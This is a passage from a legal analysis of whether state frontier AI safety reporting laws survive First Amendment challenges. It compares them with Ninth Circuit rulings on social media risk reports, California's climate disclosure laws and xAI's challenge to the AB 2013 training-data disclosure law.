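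The assessments failed strict scrutiny because the state could have encouraged voluntary content filters, educated parents and children about them, or relied on existing criminal laws. It could also have written a disclosure rule about data practices and product design that did not refer to harmful content.

The opinion is much less critical of risk reports in general. Supporters of the law had warned that the ruling would threaten other kinds of impact assessment. Smith disagreed, citing a California privacy regulation that requires businesses with data on ten million or more consumers to disclose figures such as how many people asked to have their data deleted. He said this regulation required disclosure of "purely factual information". He added that a rule requiring businesses to measure certain risks from their services and disclose them to the government "might not create a problem".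 The problem in this case was that the risk to be reported was that children would see disfavored speech.

This is probably the most useful passage in either ruling for a state defending a frontier AI law. The invented developer's test measures whether software can break into a computer, and running it doesn't require anyone to decide which ideas are bad for people. But the panel wrote only "might," and the remark wasn't necessary to the result. The panel also declined to decide whether a narrower assessment, limited to features that prolong use or collect sensitive information, would survive.

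The case is still going. The 2024 panel lifted the rest of the injunction and told Freeman to look at the other provisions more carefully. She then blocked the entire law again. On March 12, 2026, the same three judges lifted most of that order. Smith (2026), in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, faulted NetChoice for failing to show the full range of businesses and activities the law covered. The court left the law's restrictions on using children's data and on "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users) blocked because they were too vague. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the case then returned to the trial court. The impact assessments were not at issue in the second appeal, and the injunction against them stands without a final judgment.

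The two appeals also show how an AI company might plan a facial challenge. NetChoice won against the assessment requirement because every covered business had to answer the same questions, so the court could judge the requirement without guessing about unusual cases. It did much worse when it challenged the whole act. A developer would therefore do better to challenge one reporting duty that raises the same issue for everyone, such as the duty to summarize catastrophic risk assessments. The state would reply that the summaries vary too much among developers for a single ruling, since some would be mostly test scores.

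### A description of a product, or an opinion about danger?

A state's best argument is that the evaluation measures what the model can do, and the model is the product the developer sells. A business could use the result to decide whether to connect the model to its own network. On this view, the report resembles the notice about radio-frequency radiation that a California city required phone shops to give, which the Ninth Circuit has treated as commercial speech. Smith left that precedent in place in *X Corp.* His example of the managers' politics is also distinguishable, because the ability to break into a server is a property of the product, unlike a manager's party.

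The trial judge in the training-data case reasoned similarly. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he concluded that the disclosures were probably commercial because they gave the public information relevant to comparing AI models on the market. A state could add that developers published evaluation results in system cards before any law required it, which suggests the information has some commercial value.

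The comparison with phones is weak because a phone warning protects the buyer, whereas most victims of a catastrophic cyberattack would not have bought the model. The frontier laws are mainly about public safety. A customer who wants a model to find security holes in networks might even prefer one with a high dangerous-capability score. A court that takes "actual or potential transaction" seriously could find that much of a safety report was written for the public at large.

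The developer would argue that the state is making it take part in a public debate. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and so, in effect, to explain how much danger they find acceptable. They must also justify any material change to their frameworks. In *X Corp.*, Smith distinguished a company's policies from its reasons for them, and these duties require reasons. A catastrophic risk assessment also involves guesses about attackers and defenders, so a developer could say that it must "opine", the word Smith used for the children's assessments in *NetChoice*. John Coleman (2026) already reads *NetChoice* broadly. His slides for Kentucky lawmakers list AI risk assessments as a form of compelled speech and cite the case for the point that courts often strike down subjective or editorial disclosures.

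The developer's opinions might even bring its measurements under strict scrutiny. In *NetChoice*, Smith relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), under which commercial speech loses its commercial character when it is "inextricably intertwined" with fully protected speech. A summary that contains a score of six successes in ten attempts and two pages of argument about what the score means could fit that description. The state would answer that the two are easy to separate, because the developer could put the score in a table and the argument somewhere else.

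Each side's account fits only part of a frontier report. Basic release information and test results for a model on sale are probably commercial speech, but a developer's opinion about the likelihood of a catastrophe probably is not. The framework is harder to classify. Like terms of service, it commits the company to rules the company wrote, but customers don't agree to it when they buy, and much of it explains the company's thinking. A court that follows *X Corp.* closely might well treat a plain statement of the rules as commercial speech and the required explanations as protected opinion. But the panel declined to rule on the general descriptions in AB 587, so a court could decide differently.

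### If the models are expressive

A developer could go further and argue that its models are themselves a form of expression. A chatbot produces words, and its developer decides what it will discuss, what it will refuse, and what tone it will take. If those decisions resemble a platform's editorial choices, then a duty to report on them starts to resemble AB 587. In a brief supporting strict scrutiny in the *X Corp.* appeal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that speech about the editorial process isn't commercial speech (EFF 2024). The court did not reach the related argument about editorial judgment because it had already decided that strict scrutiny applied.

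Whether model outputs count as speech is unsettled. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls it obvious that they are expressive and protected. Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) argues somewhat more narrowly that many chatbot outputs are protected. But Lyons notes that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to call a language model's output speech, and that the case settled without an answer.

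In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a companion chatbot, the court found that the defendants had failed to show why words that a language model strings together are speech (Verfassungsblog, 2025). It contrasted the chatbot with an algorithm that carries out a platform's decision to remove posts supporting a particular position. Such an algorithm applies a choice that people made, and the court did not see a comparable human choice in the chatbot's output.

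A California ruling from August 2026 points in a similar direction, though it concerned social media feeds, not chatbots. Stanciuc reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026) that the judge saw personalized feeds for minors as a "mirror" of users' own interests, not as free speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks the decision for protecting a platform's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend it. Courts may divide AI products in much the same way. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said at a congressional briefing in September 2026 that some of what developers do to create AI systems is expressive and that there is "no extreme answer" (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy transcript, 2026).

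Even if a court held that models are expressive, the developer would still have to show that the report concerns the expressive part. Video games are protected speech, but a label listing the hardware a game needs would not reveal its maker's editorial views. Similarly, testing whether a model can take over a network when the model's safeguards are switched off measures its capabilities, not the developer's views about what it should be willing to do.

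The argument works better against reports on safeguards. A description of which biology questions a model refuses, and why, is close to a content moderation policy. Even a report on capability alone is partly about content, because a model helps someone make a biological weapon mainly by telling them how. A developer could point out that AB 587's categories included the distribution of controlled substances, which is mostly a matter of crime rather than politics, and that the court blocked the reports on that category along with the rest.

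The state could fairly reply that SB 53 concerns expert-level help toward mass-casualty weapons, which a developer can measure without deciding whether an idea is offensive or politically misguided. The claim that models are expressive therefore seems to be a real objection to requiring some descriptions of safeguards, but a much weaker one to requiring reports on cyberattacks or loss of control.

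### Models that only the developer uses

Every argument for treating a report as product information depends on there being a product that someone might buy. But a developer may keep a model inside the company to write software or help with research. For such a model, SB 53 mainly requires large developers to file risk summaries with the state and to describe internal use in their published frameworks.

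The actual or potential transaction in the Ninth Circuit's formula is hard to identify here. The state could argue that the company may sell the model later, or that the model helps to build products the company sells. A court might accept the first argument for a model that is weeks from release, but both arguments look strained if the company never intends to release the model. Accepting them in that case would come close to the rule that Smith rejected in *X Corp.*, under which almost any disclosure about a business's activities would be commercial.

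A state could also argue that safety reports are commercial speech because they inform investors. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that companies' disclosures of emissions from their own operations are commercial speech because they bear on capital transactions (WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). Someone buying shares in an AI company might reasonably want to know whether its internal model could escape control or attack other people's computers, since either could be very expensive.

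California has made that argument difficult for itself by keeping the internal-use summaries confidential. Investors never see the summaries, so they can't use them to decide whether to buy shares. Investors can read the parts of the published framework that deal with internal use, but those parts describe the developer's plans and give no results for a particular model.

If a court rejected both the customer and the investor arguments, California would need a separate First Amendment rule for filings with regulators, or it would have to defend the summaries under strict scrutiny. The drugmakers' challenge to Oregon's pricing law also raises the question of whether such filings get a separate rule. A developer's most capable model may be unreleased, so California's argument for applying the commercial speech tests could be weakest for the model it most wants information about.

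## What did the 2026 climate disclosure ruling decide, and how far does it carry over to AI?

In 2024, the Ninth Circuit twice rejected California's argument that reports the state required were commercial speech. On November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a three-judge panel let California require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations. But the panel blocked requirements to report the emissions of suppliers and customers and to assess how climate change might hurt the business. The frontier AI laws require both measurements and risk assessments, often in the same document, so each side of an AI case could cite this ruling.

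### The two climate laws

SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, covers companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report their greenhouse gas emissions every year in three categories, which Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines:

- Scope 1 emissions come from sources that the company directly owns or controls.
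- Scope 2 emissions come from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys and uses.
- Scope 3 covers all other indirect emissions, from sources that the company neither owns nor directly controls.

For a carmaker, Scope 1 would cover emissions from gas burned in its own factories, and Scope 2 would cover emissions from the power station that supplies them. Scope 3 would include emissions from its steel supplier's furnaces and from the cars the carmaker sells. Before the ruling, Columbia Law School's *Scope 3 Emissions in Corporate Reporting* (2025) called whether to include Scope 3, and how to measure it, a "controversial and unresolved matter." California had scheduled the first Scope 1 and 2 reports for November 10, 2026, the day after the ruling, and Scope 3 reports for 2027.

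SB 261, the Climate-Related Financial Risk Act, requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report every two years on their climate-related financial risk. The statute defines this as a material risk of harm to immediate and long-term financial outcomes. The harm may come from physical risks, such as wildfires, or from transition risks, such as new climate laws. The report must also describe what the company has done to reduce those risks or adapt to them. Companies have to follow a reporting framework that an international task force published in 2017, so the state chooses the subjects and each company supplies the content, much as under SB 53.

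Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on October 7, 2023. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

### The road to the ruling

The American Farm Bureau Federation, the US Chamber of Commerce and California business groups sued over the two laws in 2024. In August 2025, Judge Otis Wright of Los Angeles refused to block either law because he considered both to be regulations of commercial speech. The plaintiffs also argued that the federal Clean Air Act overrode the laws and that the laws unduly burdened interstate commerce, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling concerned only the First Amendment.

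The challengers replied in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief* (2025) that neither law regulates commercial speech and that both would fail any level of scrutiny. They argued that the state had no record of actual deception by companies. They also attacked the state's second justification, cutting emissions, partly because the state had previously disclaimed it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), the Chamber also argued that investors' "curiosity" is not a valid reason to compel speech.

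In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 during the appeal but let SB 253 go ahead. Its order gave no reasons, so companies could not tell whether the judges already thought SB 261 was unconstitutional. At oral argument in January 2026, the judges repeatedly raised Scope 3 emissions and the burden of reporting them, according to Akin Gump's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). According to King & Spalding (2026), Judge Jacqueline Nguyen asked whether California was defending the laws as regulations of conduct that affected speech only incidentally, since the state already regulates emissions. The opinion she later wrote treated both laws as compelled speech.

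### Why reports on a company's own emissions survived

Nguyen wrote for herself and Judge Kiyo Matsumoto, a trial judge from Brooklyn sitting with the Ninth Circuit. They held that Scope 1 and 2 reports are commercial speech because the reports contain facts about a company's own operations and "bear on capital transactions" (quoted by WilmerHale). Nguyen compared the reports to product warnings, because high emissions may signal to investors a greater risk of poor returns.

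This seems to widen the idea of a commercial transaction that the court used in 2024. In *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, Judge Smith asked whether the required speech went beyond the terms of an actual or potential transaction. A company's emissions are not a term of sale for its goods, but Nguyen looked instead at the decision to invest in the company. She also distinguished the recent cases in which courts had applied strict scrutiny. SB 253 required companies to report a figure in tons of carbon dioxide, which may embarrass them, but it did not require any company to "attribute culpability, assign moral significance to its emissions", or endorse California's climate policy.

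The majority therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. It accepted that the state has substantial interests in giving investors accurate information they would otherwise lack and in reducing emissions. On emissions, it credited studies that found reductions of about 7% to 8% under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. That effect is modest, so the court evidently didn't expect a disclosure rule to solve the whole problem. The majority rejected the business groups' narrower alternatives, such as limiting the rule to publicly traded companies or having the state estimate emissions itself.

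California also said it wanted to prevent misleading speech, but this argument failed for lack of evidence. The state argued that some companies misled consumers by advertising themselves as environmentally responsible or publicizing climate commitments. According to Morrison Foerster, the court found no evidence in the record that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people, and it added that some of the conduct the state complained of, such as using green branding while lobbying against climate legislation, was not inherently misleading.

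The requirement survived the loss on that interest because the other two were enough. That loss could matter more in a dispute over *Zauderer*, which began as a rule about correcting deceptive advertising. The majority did not decide whether *Zauderer*'s more lenient test applied. A state defending AI safety reports can therefore cite *Sanchez* to argue that measurements of a company's own operations are commercial speech, but not that they qualify for the more lenient test.

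AI developers can also still raise the Chamber's objections to applying *Zauderer*. The Chamber argued that SB 253 requires more than a limited supplement to what companies already say, that emissions data doesn't concern a product or service on offer, and that the disclosures are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. A developer could similarly argue that a required system card, a long document in its own right, is more than a limited supplement. But it would struggle to argue that a test of a model on sale doesn't concern a product on offer.

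### Why Scope 3 and the climate risk reports failed

Scope 3 reports also give emissions figures, but the majority held that they are not commercial speech. It reasoned that they concern "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain", which is too far removed from the reporting company's own operations and capital transactions. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which the requirement probably failed.

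One reason was that the court thought Scope 3 reports would not be accurate enough to justify compelling them when the state could rely on voluntary reporting or produce its own estimates. Other companies hold the data, so a reporting company would have to collect it from suppliers and contractors or estimate it from industry averages and other substitutes. The court also found the link between Scope 3 emissions and investors' decisions "too attenuated", and California had submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting would help reduce emissions.

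In the SB 253 ruling, the possibility that California could estimate emissions itself counted against the law for Scope 3 but did not defeat it for Scope 1 and 2. Scope 3 data is less reliable, which explains part of the difference. Strict scrutiny probably explains much of the rest, because it gives the state far less room to reject an alternative that burdens speech less.

The court held that SB 261 probably fails in its entirety. In the majority's view, the law compelled noncommercial speech because it required "subjective ideological assessments", including an answer to "a speculative and contested policy question". Companies had to predict future legislation, litigation and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their business models and planning. The court described these as "value-laden" judgments on a "politically fraught" subject (Stempel, 2026,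 *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, Reuters).

Applying strict scrutiny, the court again pointed to options that would compel less speech. California could have publicized information that companies already disclose, offered incentives for voluntary reports, or regulated emissions directly. The state had also failed to show that SB 261 would reduce emissions.

SB 261's failure is more surprising than Scope 3's because SB 261 was expressly about companies' finances. An investor would presumably care at least as much about a company's expected losses from wildfires as about the fuel it burned last year. But the court treated only the fuel figure as commercial speech. The kind of statement a company had to make therefore mattered, as well as its relevance to investors.

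### How settled the ruling is

Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked both laws. The judges unanimously agreed that SB 261 was likely to fail, but according to WilmerHale, Bennett concurred only in the judgment, meaning he agreed with that result without joining the majority's opinion. The holding most useful to AI regulators, that reports of a company's own emissions are commercial speech, therefore rests on two votes, one from a visiting judge.

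The decision concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court ruled only on who was likely to win. Both sides can still present more evidence to Wright, and the Chamber has said it will seek permanent injunctions. Wright must also decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable from the rest of SB 253. If it isn't, he could block the whole law, including the Scope 1 and 2 reports that the Ninth Circuit allowed. A developer challenging a frontier AI law would be less likely to get the whole law blocked this way, because all three frontier laws are severable.

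Either side could ask a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the case, and WilmerHale put the usual deadline at around November 23. News searches had found no petition as of early December 2026, though they may have missed a recent filing. Supreme Court review is also possible.

Like the 2024 rulings, *Sanchez* will generally bind later Ninth Circuit panels unless a higher court changes it. The AI training-data law could be an early test. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold a judge's refusal to block the law.

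### The lines the court drew

The ruling distinguishes a company's own operations from other people's conduct, past facts from forecasts, and economic data from contested judgments. The table applies those distinctions to the climate reports and to the two main kinds of statement in an AI safety report. The AI entries are interpretations, because *Sanchez* was not about AI.

| Required statement | Whose conduct or product it concerns | Past or future | Data or judgment | Result in *Sanchez* |
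|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | The company's own operations and the energy it buys | Past | Data | Commercial speech; likely valid |
| Scope 3 emissions | Suppliers, customers and others | Past | Data, often estimated | Noncommercial speech; likely invalid |
| SB 261 climate risk report | The company's own business, under outside pressures | Mostly future | Mostly judgment | Noncommercial speech; likely invalid |
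| Measured AI capability | The developer's own model | Past | Data | None |
| Catastrophic risk assessment | The developer's own model and how others might use it | Future | Judgment based partly on data | None |

Scope 1 and Scope 3 figures both report past emissions. The main difference is that Scope 3 emissions are connected to other people's conduct, so that connection was enough to take Scope 3 out of commercial speech. For SB 261, the court relied on the reports being both predictive and value-laden, so it remains unclear whether a forecast free of policy judgments would also have failed. A rule against all compelled forecasts would be broad, since federal securities rules already require public companies to describe the main risks to their business.

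### Measured capabilities and Scope 1

The hypothetical developer's cyberattack score shares most of the features that helped the Scope 1 disclosure requirement survive. The developer tested its own model on its own copy of a network, and "six successes in ten attempts" reports a past result. Publishing the figure doesn't require the company to say that the model is dangerous or to endorse the state's policy on AI.

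An AI capability report is easier to compare to a product warning than an emissions disclosure is. Nguyen had to rely on the capital markets to connect emissions to product warnings. If an AI model is on sale, its capability score describes an actual product, and a customer could use the score to decide how much access to give the model.

*Sanchez* also helps states answer the objection that most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have bought the model. Most people harmed by greenhouse gases have no dealings with the companies that emit them, yet the court accepted reducing emissions as a substantial interest. The reports were commercial speech because the information was useful to investors, and the state could then justify requiring them partly by the benefit to everyone else. By the same reasoning, a state could require a capability report partly to protect the public, as long as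 the report was also useful to customers or investors. The state would still need evidence that reporting helps, as California had in the emissions studies.

The link to investors' returns is less predictable for AI than for emissions. High emissions suggested lower returns, but a model that can break into networks might bring its developer either expensive lawsuits or a profitable security business. This probably doesn't defeat the investor rationale for disclosure, because information can matter to investors even if it doesn't consistently predict higher or lower returns. A privately held developer would also struggle to argue that disclosure for investors should apply only to public companies, since the majority rejected that argument for emissions.

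A bigger weakness is that AI test scores are hard to compare. Emissions have a common unit, and companies can calculate them under published accounting standards. A model's score on a cyberattack test depends on how the developer ran the test, so two developers could report the same score for models of very different ability. The court counted the unreliability of Scope 3 data against the requirement to report it. A developer could similarly argue that scores from tests run in different ways do little to inform anyone.

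The analogy is also imperfect because SB 253 specifies the quantity every company must report, while the frontier AI laws let each developer choose its tests and level of detail. California could point out that developers are free to fill their required summaries with plain measurements. But it can't defend its law as a simple requirement to publish a score, because a developer could comply without publishing one.

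### Catastrophic risk assessments and SB 261

The risk assessments look much more like the reports that the court blocked. An SB 261 report depended on guesses about future laws, lawsuits and public opinion, and a catastrophic risk assessment depends on guesses about attackers' skill, defenders' responses and whether safeguards will hold. In both cases, the state chose the concept of risk and left companies to write the analysis. That freedom did not save SB 261, just as it did not save the social media reports in *X Corp.*

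Parts of the safety framework have the same problem. The court objected to making companies say how climate change should influence their planning. A developer could argue that SB 53, by requiring it to explain how it sets thresholds and chooses protections, also compels it to take a position on how a business should respond to a disputed danger. The state would answer that a framework mostly describes the developer's actual practices, whatever the developer thinks of the underlying debate.

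California could also argue that under SB 261 a company predicts how a changing climate and the reaction to it might damage its own finances, whereas under SB 53 a developer assesses how its own model might injure other people. A furniture company has no special insight into the climate laws of the 2030s, but a developer usually knows more about its new model than anyone else does. The state therefore has a better claim under SB 53 that it is asking for information rather than opinion. The state would also find it harder to estimate the risk itself, since it can't test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation.

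But this difference makes it harder for the state to show that the report is commercial speech. SB 261's reports covered companies' own financial losses, and the court still found them noncommercial. A court may well be even less willing to treat a forecast of deaths among strangers as commercial. California would have to emphasize that the AI assessment concerns a product, which SB 261's reports generally did not.

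The state could also argue that AI risk is less political than climate policy. Hardly anyone disputes that a biological attack would be terrible, and much of the disagreement about AI concerns what models can do, which tests can partly settle. The court, by contrast, read SB 261 as requiring companies to take a position on how business ought to respond to climate change. A developer could reply that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already reflects one side of the debate. Both arguments are plausible, but if developers must report how likely a catastrophe is, the requirement seems more similar to SB 261 than different.

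### Misuse and Scope 3

A developer could draw a different argument from the Scope 3 holding. For an oil company, Scope 3 includes emissions from customers burning the fuel it sells. A terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon is also a third party acting after the company has supplied its product. On this view, a report on misuse concerns other people's conduct and is not commercial speech.

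The argument seems weak against a capability test. The Scope 3 requirement faced legal difficulty partly because companies had to obtain or estimate information that others held. An AI developer can measure whether its model gives expert-level help with a weapon without learning anything about its customers. Reporting the result is closer to stating how much carbon a barrel of oil contains than to estimating how much of the oil customers will burn.

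An assessment of the overall risk of misuse is more open to legal challenge. The developer has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how capable they are, and what they could achieve without it. It can't observe most of this before release and may have to rely on assumptions about strangers, much as companies would have relied on industry averages for Scope 3 emissions. A court could doubt the accuracy of the estimate and its connection to the developer's own operations.

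This objection does not apply equally to everything SB 53 covers. The comparison with Scope 3 is strongest for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a human has to do much of the work. The law also covers models that escape control or carry out cyberattacks largely on their own. A person may have started such a model, but the behavior the developer has to assess is largely the model's own.

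### Whether a court would divide the report

The court judged SB 253 piece by piece but rejected SB 261 as a whole, even though SB 261 reports included some ordinary facts, such as the measures a company had already adopted. A court could treat an AI law either way. SB 53 lists risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework as separate items, which would help California argue that a court should consider each one separately. California could then keep the requirement to disclose outside evaluators' role even if the court struck down the requirement to summarize risk assessments.

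A developer would answer that the items depend on one another. The results come from risk assessments, and the company took the other steps under a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The measures a company had to list under SB 261 were likewise responses to the risks it had just described, and the court did not let that requirement stand. SB 253's categories were easier to separate because a company can count the fuel it burns without taking any view of its suppliers. A developer can similarly report a model's score on a cyberattack test without giving an opinion about catastrophe, but SB 53 does not clearly require it to keep the two separate.

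## Has any AI disclosure law been tested in court?

Judges have considered one such law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it in December 2025, in *xAI v. Bonta*. A federal trial judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit heard the company's appeal on November 18. Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*, calls the case the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. Unlike the climate and social media rulings, which apply to AI developers only by analogy, the case concerns a document that developers write about their own models, although that document does not have to address danger.

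### What AB 2013 requires and what xAI published

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. It has no size threshold (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), so it applies to far more companies than SB 53 does. It exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and defense systems available only to a federal entity.

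A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The summary must address twelve topics, which appear in the extracts from the court's order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on a law professors' blog. Most of the topics call for plain facts:

- who supplied or owns the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
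- what types of data they contain, and roughly how much;
- whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated for the purpose of training.

The developer must also explain how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and why it cleaned or modified them.

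AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement, and that the state Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the requirement.

xAI posted a disclosure despite its lawsuit. According to Popular AI, it names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. OpenAI's disclosure is similar, listing public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, learned from a particular drawing might find a source and a range of dates to check, but no list of works.

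These summaries are so thin that xAI has trouble arguing that a paragraph about "public internet data" destroys a trade secret, and California has trouble arguing that it tells a buyer much.

### The complaint and Judge Bernal's order

xAI filed its complaint on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Besides the First Amendment claim, it argued that the state was taking its property without compensation and that the law was too vague to follow. On January 16, 2026, it asked for a preliminary injunction. The motion described the law as "a content- and viewpoint-based requirement that triggers and fails strict scrutiny", Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports.

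Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for central California, denied the motion on March 4. He started from strict scrutiny, so California needed the summaries to count as commercial speech, and he found that they probably did. The summaries don't propose a sale, but he relied on Ninth Circuit cases that treat a disclosure as commercial if it informs people about an actual or potential transaction. People could use the summaries to decide which AI model to use or trust.

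xAI had argued that the state was really trying to influence what its models express. It pointed to a passage about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal replied that the passage came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from any legislator or from the law's text. He saw nothing political in a customer wanting to know whether a model had learned from certain medical data. Some people would use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased, but he thought customers were entitled to do that, and that it was only one of many possible uses.

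The excerpt from the Institute for Law & AI's commentary on the case reaches a similar view. It notes that AB 2013 does not require developers to report bias or measures against it. xAI's other argument for heightened scrutiny relied on the law's exemptions. The commentary describes this argument as weak because exempting security and defense systems does not obviously favor any viewpoint.

Bernal then had to choose between the two commercial speech tests, *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the required summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, as *Zauderer* requires. But he thought the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and that this case was even further from misleading advertising than one in which the Court had preferred *Central Hudson*. He therefore applied *Central Hudson*. A brief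 supporting California misstates this, referring to the "*Zauderer* framework on which the district court relied".

On the state's interest, xAI said it was far from clear that its training data was of any value to consumers. Bernal thought this "strains credulity", because it implied that no customer could learn anything useful about a model from a description of its data. But he acknowledged that later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law was broader than necessary. He also repeated the rule that consumer curiosity alone generally does not justify compelling speech.

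The judge found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. States should take only limited comfort from this, because he thought the company might win once both sides had gathered evidence, even though he considered the required information ordinary and useful to buyers.

xAI lost partly because of how it built its case. It challenged the law only as applied to itself, which spared it the full accounting of a law's applications that *Moody* requires for a facial challenge. But it then had to show how the law affected xAI in particular. When it asked whether the law covered systems licensed from other companies, Bernal answered that it had not alleged that it had any. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals"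 concerning the AI industry. A developer challenging a safety report would face the same demand for specifics. It would probably have to tell a judge which test result it wanted to withhold and what publishing the result would cost.

The vagueness claim also failed at this stage. Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but the statute follows the phrase with a precise list of topics.

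### What xAI argues on appeal

xAI's opening brief to the Ninth Circuit, filed in May, called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The company had already set out much of its theory in March, in a Supreme Court brief supporting the drugmakers who object to Oregon's pricing law. The Ninth Circuit had upheld that law in August 2025, in a decision called *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, and Bernal relied on it when he treated the training summaries as commercial speech.

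*Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (Burnham, Mehes, Nickas and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lenient tests apply only when a company has chosen to speak commercially, for instance by advertising. The state may then restrict the advertisement or require an addition that keeps it from misleading people. If the company has said nothing, there is no commercial speech to regulate, and an order to speak is "just compelling speech". On this view, neither test fits, because *Central Hudson* concerned New York's restrictions on what a utility said, and *Zauderer* concerned corrections to advertising, which California isn't making.

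They also argue that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limit. Customers would like to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, or how many hours a junior banker at Goldman Sachs works. If information becomes commercial whenever a buyer might care about it, a state can demand almost any information from a company that sells a product. The second half of the test then adds little protection, because making companies inform consumers always advances a state's claimed interest in informing them.

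This circularity is a weakness in the defense of disclosure laws, and Bernal's order does not fully answer it. The claim that silence is always outside commercial speech is harder to accept. It would subject required disclosures of drug side effects and the fat content of food to strict scrutiny unless an exception applied. The brief seems to recognize this problem, since it allows in a footnote that "health and safety warnings" may also fall within *Zauderer* because of their long history.

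The passage most relevant to AI safety reports lists things that a company may keep to itself even though customers and governments may want to know them. The list includes "what internal analysis shows about a product's efficacy and its flaws", which closely describes a dangerous-capability evaluation. xAI's theory would therefore protect the hypothetical developer's cyberattack score as well as its training data.

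According to an opposing brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST, 2026), xAI's opening brief added several arguments specific to AB 2013. xAI argued that the Oregon case is different because that law sends information to an agency first, whereas AB 2013 makes developers publish it themselves. It also argued that it has no economic motive to make the disclosures and would rather not. It compared the two topics that require developers to state a purpose with the hate speech reports in *X Corp.*, and described choices about training data as editorial judgments. LASST says xAI no longer argues that the summaries are nonfactual or controversial. If so, the appeal is mainly about what counts as commercial speech and whether *Zauderer* applies beyond deceptive advertising.

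xAI also continues to press its trade secret and vagueness claims. Its reply brief, filed in September, says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, as Popular AI reports.

### California's answer and its supporters

In its July 15 brief, California called the summaries "classic commercial speech" because they help customers choose among AI models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argued that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret that the law would force it to publish. California wants the court to go further than Bernal did and apply the more lenient test because, as Transformer explains, even intermediate scrutiny would give companies stronger grounds to sue and delay laws.

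LASST, joined by a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, made the most detailed case for *Zauderer*. It pointed out that the Ninth Circuit "squarely" addressed the issue in 2019, in a case about cell phone radiation notices, and held that *Zauderer* is not limited to preventing deception. This is a strong point against Bernal's choice of test, because a trial judge must follow the circuit's precedents, and the 2019 case also involved a company that had not misled anyone. The Supreme Court's own uses of *Zauderer* help xAI more, but a Ninth Circuit panel can't easily set aside the circuit's reading of them.

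The brief answers the argument about economic motive by citing a footnote in *Stolfi*, where the court said judges commonly treat product disclosures as commercial even when they go against the company's interest. A drugmaker, for example, has no commercial reason to announce a dangerous drug interaction. The footnote would help a state defend safety reports, because courts in the 2024 rulings on social media and children's privacy counted the absence of an economic motive against the state. If later panels follow *Stolfi*, a requirement to disclose embarrassing test results need not fail for that reason.

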